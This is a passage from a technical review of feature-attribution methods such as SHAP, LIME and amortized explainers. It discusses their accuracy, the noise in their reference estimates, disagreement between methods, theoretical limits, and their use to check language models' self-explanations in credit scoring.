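Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, returned to the idea of training on labels, but used rough estimates instead of exact values. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of the labels that similar inputs receive. If the labels are too high as often as they are too low, the errors cancel. Write $\phi$ for the exact values, $\tilde\phi$ for the noisy labels and $\hat\phi$ for the network's output. For labels without systematic bias,

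$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi-\tilde\phi\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2+N$$

where $N$ is the variance of the labels. The network cannot change $N$, so reducing its error on the noisy labels also reduces its error on the exact values. Noise makes training slower, whereas bias makes the network learn the wrong function.

Covert and colleagues trained networks on estimates from three sampling methods. SGD-Shapley had the lowest squared error of the three, but it is biased, and the network trained on its estimates was less accurate than the estimates themselves. The networks trained on KernelSHAP and permutation sampling were more accurate than the estimates they learned from.

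In the main experiment, a network learned from 9,469 photographs, each divided into 196 patches and labelled with a KernelSHAP estimate from 512 samples. The network's squared error was about the same as KernelSHAP's with 20,000 samples, roughly 40 times as many. Training for 50 passes through the data took about as much computation as 183 extra KernelSHAP samples per photograph.

Covert and colleagues could check this because they ran KernelSHAP with a million samples to produce the image references that the FastSHAP tests lacked. The network was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples, so the squared error in the references should be only about a fiftieth of the error they were measuring. However, the computation limited them to references for 100 photographs, and a failure that affects one photograph in a hundred has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of that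 size.

A low loss limits the error in FastSHAP's scores, but the limit gets looser as the number of features grows. With many features, a network could in theory have a nearly perfect loss and still be inaccurate. This had no visible effect at 196 patches. For the same amount of computing, the two methods were about equally accurate, with FastSHAP slightly more accurate at the largest computing budget.

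### Why LIME is harder to copy

The same approach worked less well for LIME. Covert and colleagues used a version without the complexity penalty, which Ribeiro and colleagues had included to limit each explanation to a short list of features. The network had a lower squared error than its noisy training labels, but its rank correlation with the reference was worse, so it ordered the patches less accurately than the labels did.

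This happened because LIME gave most photographs very small attributions and a few photographs much larger ones. For example, one of ten loan applicants might have scores of 20 and minus 10, while the other nine have scores below 1 in magnitude. A network that predicts the first applicant's scores correctly and outputs zeros for the rest would have a very small average squared error, even though nine applicants would get no useful explanation.

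Shapley values largely avoid this problem because they must sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which keeps their scale fairly steady. LIME's image version relies mostly on copies of the image with about half the patches missing. The classifier's confidence is often still very high at that point, so removing one more patch hardly changes the output and LIME's scores are close to zero.

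Covert and colleagues tried rescaling each label so that every photograph counted equally. The rank correlations were then modestly better than the labels' own, at least when the labels were very noisy, but the squared error became worse than that of the labels. Rescaling also introduces some bias, since the right factor depends on exact scores that nobody has. A developer who reports only squared error against LIME could therefore make either version look better by choosing whether to rescale.

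### When the reference is noisy

Text is difficult because a review can have hundreds of words and a single phrase may determine the prediction. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) first measured how much the usual estimates vary by chance. They ran each sampling method five times on the same 500 texts, changing only the random seed. One classifier judged whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative. The other judged whether the first sentence in a pair from the MNLI dataset supports the second, contradicts it or does neither.

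| Method | Rank correlation between runs, Yelp | Top five words in common, Yelp | Rank correlation between runs, MNLI | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.76 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 0.75 | 184 |

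Earlier papers had commonly used KernelSHAP with 25, 200 or 2,000 samples. With 200 samples, two runs on the same review agree on about one of the five most important words, so a new method that agrees with SHAP at that setting is largely matching sampling noise. Squared error doesn't reveal the problem here either. With 25 samples, the mean squared difference between two Yelp runs rounds to 0.00, the lowest of any setting, even though the rankings are almost unrelated.

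Yang and colleagues used permutation sampling with 25 orders as their reference and trained a language model to predict the score it gives each word. On new texts, the language model's rank correlation with the reference was 0.61 for Yelp and 0.42 for MNLI. KernelSHAP's was 0.51 for Yelp and 0.60 for MNLI with 2,000 samples, and 0.70 and 0.74 with 8,000 samples. The language model took less than 0.05 seconds per text, while the reference method took about three minutes for a Yelp review.

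Noise in the reference explains some of the shortfall. If the noise in each run is independent, a perfect explainer's correlation with a single run would be roughly the square root of the correlation between runs. That ceiling is 0.92 for Yelp and 0.87 for MNLI, and dividing by it raises the explainer's results only to about 0.66 and 0.48. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the explainer. The rule is exact for ordinary correlations and only approximate for rank correlations, but the corrected results are far enough below 1 that even a sizable error would not change this conclusion.

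The squared errors look much better, at least for Yelp, but the two Yelp figures can't be on the same scale. The explainer's squared error is 0.0000045, while a second run of the reference method has 0.0066. An explainer can't predict the random part of a reference run, so on average its squared error must be at least half the squared difference between two runs. Yang and colleagues treat rank correlation as their main measure, and it is the safer one here.

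They also count it as an advantage that a trained explainer always gives the same scores for the same text. This makes the scores repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. When they retrained the explainer on the same data with different seeds, the scores from the resulting networks had rank correlations of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. Chance still affects the scores during training, but someone who sees only the finished network can't detect it.

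Yang and colleagues then tested faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy fell. The amortized explainer did better than KernelSHAP with 200 samples but worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000. Yet on Yelp, the explainer had agreed with the reference more closely than the 2,000-sample version had. Even among estimates of the same Shapley values, then, a higher rank correlation with the reference doesn't always mean greater faithfulness.

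Extra sampling can correct some of the errors. Yang and colleagues used the explainer's scores as a starting point and added two random orders of ordinary sampling, which raised the correlation on Yelp from 0.61 to 0.64. With two orders but without that starting point, the correlation was 0.52. With five orders, the starting point made little difference, as the correlation was 0.71 with it and 0.69 without it.

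### Finding the inputs where a fast explainer fails

An average hides errors in individual explanations, and these errors can affect people who see explanations one at a time, like the analysts who saw amortized explanations in a 2026 fraud study. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a pizza review that a classifier had labelled negative. The slow reference method highlighted the words "not amazing". The amortized explainer missed them and highlighted "Better than", which comes from a favourable comparison with chain restaurants.

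Their remedy is to predict which inputs the fast explainer will handle badly and use more computation on those. They tested two warning signals. Deep uncertainty is how much an input's scores vary across 20 copies of the explainer, each trained with a different random seed. Learned uncertainty is the output of another network, trained to predict the squared gap between the fast explainer's scores and a sampled estimate.

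Both signals can be misleading. Twenty explainers trained on the same kind of label can all make the same mistake, so their agreement does not guarantee that they are accurate. The second network is trained on noisy sampled estimates, so a large predicted gap may reflect poor sampling rather than a poor explainer.

Both signals still worked well when Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the scores with computationally intensive references. The table gives the fast explainer's mean squared error over all inputs and over the half rated safest using the signals. The last column is calculated from the other two.

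| Dataset | All inputs | Safest half | Remaining half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News articles | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen (toxic and harmless statements) | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On the census and Toxigen data, the riskier half of the inputs had about eight times the error of the safer half, so the overall average represents neither half well. The signals separated the inputs much less on the news articles. On the two text datasets, sorting inputs by learned uncertainty worked almost as well as sorting them by their true errors.

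For the inputs that look risky, Monteiro Paes and colleagues blend the fast scores with a sampled estimate:

$$\lambda\,\hat\phi_{\text{fast}}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat\phi_{\text{sampled}}$$

They group inputs by uncertainty and choose the $\lambda$ for each group that gives the smallest squared error against a separate sampled estimate. The blend had a lower error than sampling alone, even where the sampled scores were worse than the fast ones. The user decides how many inputs get blended scores. If a sampled estimate takes 1,000 evaluations and the bank can run an average of 201 per applicant, it can use the blend for one applicant in five.

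Blending one review in five on Yelp raised the rank correlation with the reference from about 0.2 to more than 0.3. The initial 0.2 is far below the 0.61 that Yang and colleagues reported for the same kind of explainer and the same Yelp classifier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained their explainer on 2,000 reviews, about a tenth as many as Yang and colleagues used, with labels from 12 random orders instead of 25. They also used a different reference, KernelSHAP with about 8,000 evaluations, which is close to the setting at which Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.63 between runs. By the same rule of thumb, a perfect explainer would score about 0.79 against this reference. An agreement figure is therefore of little use to readers unless they also know how much data the explainer was trained on and how stable the reference is.

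Like squared error, the warning signals do not reliably show whether the features are in the right order. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found inputs with a large squared error whose features were in nearly the right order, and the signals did not always put the worst rankings in the risky group. Since learned uncertainty can predict any measure of disagreement, a developer who cares about the order of the features could train it on rank correlation instead.

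### When the model's own output varies

So far the randomness has come from the explanation method, and the model has always given the same output for the same input. A language model usually samples each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examined how this affects Shapley values.

The scores may not sum to the difference they are supposed to explain if the program calls the model afresh each time and its output for the same subset varies. In the ordinary calculation, the output for each intermediate subset counts positively towards some features' scores and negatively towards others', and these contributions cancel in the total. They may not cancel if they come from different calls. Suppose the model for the patient with a fever and a cough returns 10 for fever alone on one call and 8 on another,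 and its other outputs stay the same. If the calculation uses the 10 for fever's score and the 8 for cough's, fever gets 5 and cough gets 6. The scores sum to 11, but the difference to be explained is 10.

Caching solves this by storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it. The scores then sum correctly, and with ten features the number of calls falls from 10,240 to 1,024. But each stored answer is still random, so a second run with an empty cache could produce different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching may make the model seem less random to users than it is.

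One study compared several methods on prompts listing four to ten symptoms and asking GPT-4.1 mini for the likely disease. It scored each subset of symptoms by how similar in meaning the model's answer was to its answer for the full list. The "gold standard" was the full Shapley calculation with a fresh model call every time. The cached version stayed closest to it as the number of symptoms changed. Removing one symptom at a time gave erratic results, and a cheaper method that calculates Shapley values within a sliding window of three symptoms fell in between.

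That gold standard varies randomly from run to run. The cached and uncached versions use the same formula, so when the model's answers vary, the difference between the versions comes from noise, not from a flaw in caching. Naudot and colleagues do not report a comparison of two uncached runs, which would have shown how much noise to expect. Yang and colleagues' repeated runs showed this for text classifiers.

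The model's average output for each subset would be a more stable target. Naudot and colleagues note that repeated calls reduce the noise, but that the scores still may not add up if every use of a subset triggers new calls. Storing one average per subset would address both problems, but with ten symptoms and 20 calls per subset, explaining a single answer would take 20,480 calls to the model.

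## Whether LIME and SHAP are sound enough to be the standard

An explainer that matches SHAP perfectly also reproduces its faults. The bank's argument from agreement therefore depends on its third premise, that SHAP's scores are a valid explanation of the decision. If LIME and SHAP both measure the same thing well, they should agree with each other and with other established methods, and they should give the right answer when researchers already know how a model works.

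### When established methods disagree

Grading an explanation by its agreement with other explanations became common practice during a dispute about attention weights. Many language networks give each word a weight when they combine the words of a text, and people often take a large weight to mean that the word mattered. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared these weights with two simple kinds of attribution: gradient scores, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the output moves when the word is removed. The rankings correlated only weakly, and Jain and Wallace took this as evidence against attention as a faithful explanation. They also argued that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Other researchers then offered higher correlations with gradient or leave-one-out scores as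 evidence that their modified attention weights were more faithful.

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked whether established methods could pass the same test. They compared LIME, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) and two fast versions of SHAP for neural networks. They ran all five on 500 texts from each of five datasets, using a BiLSTM (an older type of network that reads words in sequence) and DistilBERT (a small Transformer). They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

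| Network | Established methods with one another | Attention with established methods |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55 percent of word pairs the same way, compared with 50 percent by chance. On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the established methods slightly better than those methods agreed with one another, so if this evidence is reason to reject attention, it is also reason to reject LIME and DeepLIFT.

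Sampling noise can't explain all of the disagreement. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT involve no random sampling, yet on one set of film reviews their correlation was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. Ranking every word probably lowers the correlations. A few strongly positive or negative words usually determine how a review is classified, and the order of the rest is close to arbitrary. Two methods could therefore agree on the important words and still correlate weakly.

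Neely and colleagues conclude that explanation methods can't be graded by agreement. Such a test would work only if there were one ideal ranking and methods improved steadily as they approached it. But a ranking compresses a model's behaviour so much that several rankings may be equally faithful. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, for instance, there may be no fact about which one matters more. The example of the patient with a fever and a cough shows the same problem on a smaller scale, since scores of 0, 3.33 and 5 were all correct under their own definitions.

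This argument doesn't apply to a method meant only to estimate Shapley values for a stated value function, because each input then has one correct set of values. Neely and colleagues themselves accept rank correlation when a true ranking exists.

### How disagreement looks to the people who use explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

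Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose SHAP gives the refused loan applicant minus 20 for missed payments, minus 12 for debt and plus 7 for the long-held job, while LIME gives minus 10, minus 15 and minus 2. Taking all three features as the top three, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features in common | 1 |
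| Sign agreement | Top features in common with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in common at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features in common with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

A developer could thus report anything from complete agreement to none for one pair of explanations. Agreement also depends on the number of features. One of the datasets, on criminal defendants, has seven features, and the analysis compared the top five. Two random sets of five out of seven share 71 percent of their members on average, so high feature agreement on that dataset means little.

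Across six methods and four datasets, the methods disagreed most on text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top words had the same rank. On photographs, however, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95 percent of their top patches. Here, both methods score the same patches by fitting a linear model to copies of the photograph with some patches hidden, so their scores can differ in fewer ways. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

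In a follow-up, about 25 researchers and practitioners saw conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They picked KernelSHAP 67 percent of the time when it disagreed with another method. But in 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement. SHAP is the standard partly because people choose explanations in ways like these.

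LIME and SHAP can seem to agree on which features matter and still rank them differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a default-prediction model on 32,581 loan applications and used both methods to rank its 17 input columns by average importance. The two top tens shared eight features, but only one feature appeared in both top threes, and LIME's first feature, owning a home outright, was eleventh for SHAP. The Kendall correlation among the eight shared features was 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few features. Two random top tens drawn from 17 columns would share about six features on average, and eight or more about 5 percent of the time, so even the overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

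These were rankings of average importance, with SHAP averaged over 100 applicants and LIME over 50, so they don't show how the methods differ on one person. Some of the gap may also come from the methods' different units. Suppose owning a home changes a model's output by 10 points, regardless of the other features, and one applicant in ten owns one. A LIME coefficient for ownership can be 10 for every applicant. SHAP gives owners 9 points and everyone else 1 point in the opposite direction, so the average size of its values is 1.8. A rare feature with a strong effect can therefore rank high for LIME and low for SHAP even when both methods are correct.

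### Several quantities called SHAP

It is not entirely clear what "close to SHAP" means, because different versions of SHAP can give different results. Neely and colleagues tested two fast versions, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both aim to approximate Shapley values but take different shortcuts. The average correlation between them was 0.28 overall and 0.09 on DistilBERT.

The choice of value function would separate the versions even if every calculation were exact. Suppose a model returns 10 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and ignores everything else. Half of the bank's applicants have a high income, and exactly those applicants own homes. For an applicant with both, three common rules give three sets of scores:

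| Rule for absent features | Income | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (low income, no home) | 10 | 0 |
| Marginal | 5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The conditional rule gives half the credit to home ownership, which the model never uses, because owning a home reveals a person's income. The marginal rule avoids this, but only by running the model on people who don't exist, such as homeowners with low incomes. Chen and colleagues called this a choice between being true to the model and true to the data, and argued that neither is right for every purpose, as Patel (2026) recounts in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. A bank that wants to know whether its model uses home ownership needs the marginal rule.

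That rule also creates a security problem, which LIME shares. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but recognises the artificial inputs and makes unbiased predictions on them, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

Choices made before running SHAP can also change the scores. Patel tested the common practice of discretizing a feature, or replacing its exact values with a few bins. A random forest predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. Patel left the forest unchanged but replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of a bin, using three, five or ten bins of equal width or roughly equal population. Patel then used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people under each arrangement.

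Re-running each method with nothing changed showed how much its scores varied from noise alone. KernelSHAP's score for age moved by 2.4 to 59 times its noise. LIME's moved by more than its noise in only two of the six arrangements, mainly because LIME was much noisier. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of people. Feature rankings hardly changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

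The figure of 59 is so large because KernelSHAP's noise was tiny. The actual movement was about two percentage points of predicted probability with three wide bins, and about a tenth of a point with ten. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning the ages is the same as explaining the original model for a person of a different age, compared with a background of people whose ages have also changed. With three equal-width bins, for example, everyone under 41 becomes 29. The movement is therefore not a fault in the Shapley calculation. A developer who reports agreement with SHAP should specify the value function, the background data and the form of the inputs, because a mismatch in any of them can look like an error in the new method.

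### Tests with known answers

Comparing methods with each other can't show which one is right. Researchers have therefore turned to models simple enough that they can read each feature's contribution from the formula, which should give them a correct answer to check each method against.

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used logistic regression and naive Bayes, two classifiers whose log odds (the logarithm of the odds of one class against another) are a sum with one term for each feature. They treated these terms as the true scores and compared explanations of the log odds with them on 20 datasets. The average rank correlations were modest:

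| Method | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Local permutation importance | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The third method replaces one feature with values from other people and averages the change in output. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues were surprised that it won, and left the reason as an open question. The algebra suggests an answer. Write $g_j(x_j)$ for feature $j$'s term in the log odds and $\bar g_j$ for its average over the data. Then

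$$\text{permutation score}=\bar g_j-g_j(x_j),\qquad \text{Shapley value (marginal rule)}=g_j(x_j)-\bar g_j$$

The two scores differ only in sign, and the test compared their absolute values. With the same background data, exact Shapley values would therefore have tied with permutation importance, at least on the two-class datasets. KernelSHAP's lower figures must come from its sampling, its settings or different background data, not from the definition of Shapley values.

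The rest of the shortfall arises because the formula above subtracts the average, while the test's "true" scores do not. Suppose a risk model adds 1 point for each year of age and 10 for each missed payment. An applicant aged 41 has missed two payments, while the average applicant is 40 and has missed half a payment. The raw terms are 41 for age and 20 for missed payments, so age looks like the main reason for the applicant's risk. SHAP gives 1 for age and 15 for missed payments, which better explains how this applicant differs from others. If the developer counted age from 18 and adjusted the model's constant to match, the raw age term would fall from 41 to 23 without changing any prediction.

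Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed how they scaled the data for logistic regression. With their usual scaling, LIME scored higher than SHAP (0.50 to 0.40). When they scaled by medians and quartiles instead, SHAP scored higher (0.62 to 0.32), though the models' accuracy barely changed.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, corrected for the missing average and got nearly the opposite result. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of scores are in the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated. In six of seven tests on real data, SHAP's error was at most 0.003. In the seventh, on images of handwritten digits, it was 0.049. LIME's error ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

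Exact Shapley values were bound to do well here, because for a sum of separate terms they equal those terms minus their averages. LIME was at a disadvantage because it estimates a slope, which Carmichael and Scheirer multiplied by the feature's value to get a contribution. Even a perfect estimate of the slope could therefore give the wrong contribution. For example, if the true term is $x^2$ and $x$ is 3, the slope is 6 and the product is 18, but the term contributes only 9.

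They also tried SHAPR, which estimates conditional Shapley values, and were surprised to find it less accurate than ordinary SHAP. One likely cause, as in the income example, is that the conditional rule spreads credit to correlated features, so even a perfect estimate will differ from the terms in the formula.

Models with interactions should be harder to explain, and in 2,000 randomly generated formulas every method's errors grew with the number of features and interactions. But when features interact, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the features' scores and compare only the total. Exact marginal Shapley values always give the correct total, so SHAP's growing errors should come from estimation. The test can't show whether SHAP divides the credit properly within the group. For the patient with a fever and a cough, the two scores would only have to sum to 10, so 5 and 5 would pass, and so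 would 9 and 1.

A different kind of method did better on another benchmark. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) trained a network on three made-up features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They defined a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when the feature's value drops by one step. Plain gradients scored 0.98, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match.

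A one-step change is almost a gradient by definition, so the winner is no surprise. KernelSHAP instead measured the effect of replacing a feature's whole value with 0. It used a low 25 samples, but three features have only eight subsets, so sampling probably matters little here. It may matter more in the same benchmark's time-series test, where KernelSHAP treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature and scored 0.007, while LIME scored 0.44.

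SHAP therefore matches the right answer almost perfectly when that answer is defined as a contribution relative to the average, and much less well when it is defined as a slope or a raw term. Such tests are good at catching faulty software, but they can't show which definition a bank should use, because the researcher chooses the definition when writing down the right answer. Some failures are harder to blame on the choice of definition. Camburu and colleagues (2019), cited by Neely and colleagues, found that LIME and SHAP tend to rank a word that contributed nothing to the prediction as the most important.

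### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoid choosing a true score for each feature. They reason that an explanation which describes a model should allow someone to reproduce its predictions. Their test takes four steps:

1. Explain many training cases, and plot each feature's scores against its values.
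2. Average the scores within 20 bins to turn each plot into a curve.
3. For a new case, read off one number from each feature's curve and add these to a constant.
4. Compare the total with the model's actual output.

The result is an $R^2$, where 1 means perfect reproduction and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the model's average output. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Partial dependence, an older method that plots the average prediction as one feature varies, scored 0.70. When Selbæk and Hammer scrambled the SHAP curves, the $R^2$ fell to −0.42, so the test responds to the explanation's content.

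Much of LIME's deficit comes from scale, because ridge regression shrinks its coefficients. Rescaling each curve to fit the model raised LIME to 0.76 and SHAP to 0.82. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer made curves from the model's own predictions, without using any explanation, and rescaled them in the same way. These averaged 0.78, above LIME and only 0.04 below SHAP.

SHAP's lead also depends on correlated features. With independent features, partial dependence provably gives the best possible additive summary, and it beat SHAP on five synthetic datasets, but by only 0.005. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP led by 0.096.

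This is the best evidence here for preferring SHAP to LIME as a reference, but it concerns general patterns, and the averaging in step 2 can hide large errors in one applicant's scores. The test also does a poor job of distinguishing versions of SHAP. A marginal and a conditional version of TreeSHAP differed by less than 0.001. In the income example, scores of 5 and 0 rebuild the model just as well as 2.5 and 2.5 do, because income and home ownership always go together, but only the scores of 5 and 0 show the bank that its model ignores home ownership.

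Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests instead of agreement, but those tests need checking too. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations to see which measures would detect the damage. Infidelity failed to detect scrambled curves, and two measures that reward concentrated scores rated the damaged explanations as better than the intact ones.

### What the theorems rule out

A bank often wants to tell a refused applicant what to change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that SHAP can be no better than guessing for this purpose. Their result covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline, which is called local accuracy when describing Shapley values. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, that model's scores are the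 sums of the other two models' scores.

In the simplest case, a model uses only one feature, income. Suppose it gives an applicant a 55 percent chance of repaying, and its average prediction over everyone is 80 percent. Completeness requires the score for income to be minus 25 percentage points, whether a small raise would increase or decrease the applicant's predicted chance of repaying.

With more features, by the theorem, a flexible enough class of models, such as neural networks, always contains both possibilities for the same score. In the worst case, using the score to infer the direction of a small change is then no better than ignoring it. The same is true of inferring whether the model responds to a feature at all near this applicant. The theorem does not apply to LIME, because LIME's scores need not add up to the prediction, but its slope may still be wrong.

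Defenders of SHAP have two good replies. The first is that the theorem doesn't show that SHAP usually fails, only that it can, and a trained lending model may be much smoother than the models in the proof. With a linear model, for example, anyone who knows the applicant's income and the average income can work out the direction of income's effect exactly from the SHAP score. The second is that SHAP compares an applicant with a baseline and was never meant to measure a slope. This is true, but it means the bank shouldn't use SHAP for advice on what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly, which the bank could do by raising the income on the form and checking how the model's output changes.

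In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct classifiers in which irrelevant features get larger Shapley values than relevant ones, and relevant features can get zero. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

In a similar example, a bank adds 1 point to the interest rate on every guaranteed loan. On ordinary loans it adds nothing for borrowers in work and 4 points for those out of work. Half of all loans are guaranteed and, independently, half of all borrowers are in work, so the average surcharge is 1.5 points. A borrower in work who takes a guaranteed loan pays a surcharge of 1 point, which is due entirely to the guarantee, since employment doesn't affect the rate on guaranteed loans.

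With the marginal rule, the Shapley value of the guarantee is 0 and that of employment is minus 0.5. The guarantee lowers the expected surcharge from 1.5 to 1 when it comes first and raises it from 0.5 to 1 when it comes after employment, so its effects cancel. Employment lowers the expected surcharge from 1.5 to 0.5 when it comes first and changes nothing when it comes second. A borrower who read these scores would conclude that employment had fixed the rate and the guarantee had not, when the reverse is true.

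One reply is that the scores correctly measure something else, namely how each fact moves the expected surcharge away from the average. Another is that the fault lies in the value function. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the features in $S$ are enough to determine the outcome and 0 otherwise, the Shapley formula gives the guarantee 1 and employment 0. Marques-Silva and Huang have since worked with colleagues on value functions that avoid the problem, so their objection is now better understood as one to SHAP as normally computed than to Shapley's formula. Neither reply helps a developer whose network copies ordinary SHAP, since the network will reproduce the misleading zero. Constructed examples can't show how often such cases arise in working credit models.

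### Checking what language models say about themselves

Despite these doubts, researchers now use SHAP to check the explanations that language models give for their own answers. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave details of loans from the lender LendingClub to three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and asked for the probability of repayment. They also asked each model whether each feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They then computed SHAP values for 250 loans and treated a mismatch between these values and a model's stated effects as a warning that its explanation was unfaithful.

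AlMarri and colleagues compare the models' answers with SHAP values in detail for two features. On loan grade, the answers matched the SHAP values. All three models also answered that a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. The SHAP values broadly agreed for two of them, but for Gemma 2 they turned positive at high ratios. The researchers write in their abstract that self-explanations often fail to align with SHAP, but report in their analysis that the two often align, with notable exceptions. Two features are too few to establish how often they align in general.

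The mismatch for Gemma 2 has several possible causes. The model's description of itself may be wrong. The SHAP values may be inaccurate, because the estimate used only four random orders of 21 features for each loan, which already took about 440 calls to the model. Or the two may not be comparable, because the description gave one general direction for a feature, while SHAP compared each loan with five typical ones. The researchers could instead raise the debt ratio on the same 250 applications, changing nothing else, and see whether the predicted probability fell. This test would take fewer calls to the model and be easier to interpret.

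SHAP is a fairer check when a language model's job is to put existing scores into words. Pratama and Tseng gave Phi-2, a small language model, the top drivers of a credit decision with their combined SHAP and LIME scores, and asked it for a short explanation. In the one case they audited, Phi-2 wrote that the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture all raised the risk, though all three had negative scores. It also left out the loan size, which had by far the largest score. These are errors even if SHAP and LIME were wrong about the credit model, because the text was supposed to report the scores. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking the features and signs in each explanation against the scores before anyone reads the text, and using a fixed template when they don't match.

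## Experiments with lay participants

The papers that introduced LIME and SHAP both reported experiments with people, and a developer who offers agreement with SHAP as evidence for a new explainer is relying partly on the credibility of those experiments. Participants in the LIME experiments used its explanations to complete tasks, while those in the SHAP experiments were never shown SHAP scores.

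### Choosing and repairing a classifier with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, to choose between two classifiers that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first was trained on the raw messages, which are full of misleading clues. For example, the word "Posting" occurs in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those are about atheism. The second was trained on a version with many of these clues removed. The first classifier was more accurate on further messages from the same collection (94.0 percent against 88.6), but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects, where the clues didn't help (57.3 percent against 69.0).

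Each worker saw six messages, with up to six highlighted words for each classifier, and chose the classifier that would do better in the real world. Workers did this well with every kind of highlighting, and better with LIME than with a cruder method that removes influential words one by one until the prediction changes. No worker chose from the messages and predictions alone, so the experiment can't show how much LIME improves on having no explanation. The task also suited lay people, who can see at once that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

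In another experiment, workers tried to repair the raw classifier. Ten of them each looked at ten explained messages and marked words that the classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without each worker's marked words, which produced ten new classifiers, and passed each one to five more workers. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each chain of three workers spent only about 11 minutes in total. This is good evidence that the explanations are useful, because the experiment measured accuracy on pages the workers had never seen instead of asking for opinions. A comparison group that deleted words from a plain list of the most common ones would have made the evidence stronger.

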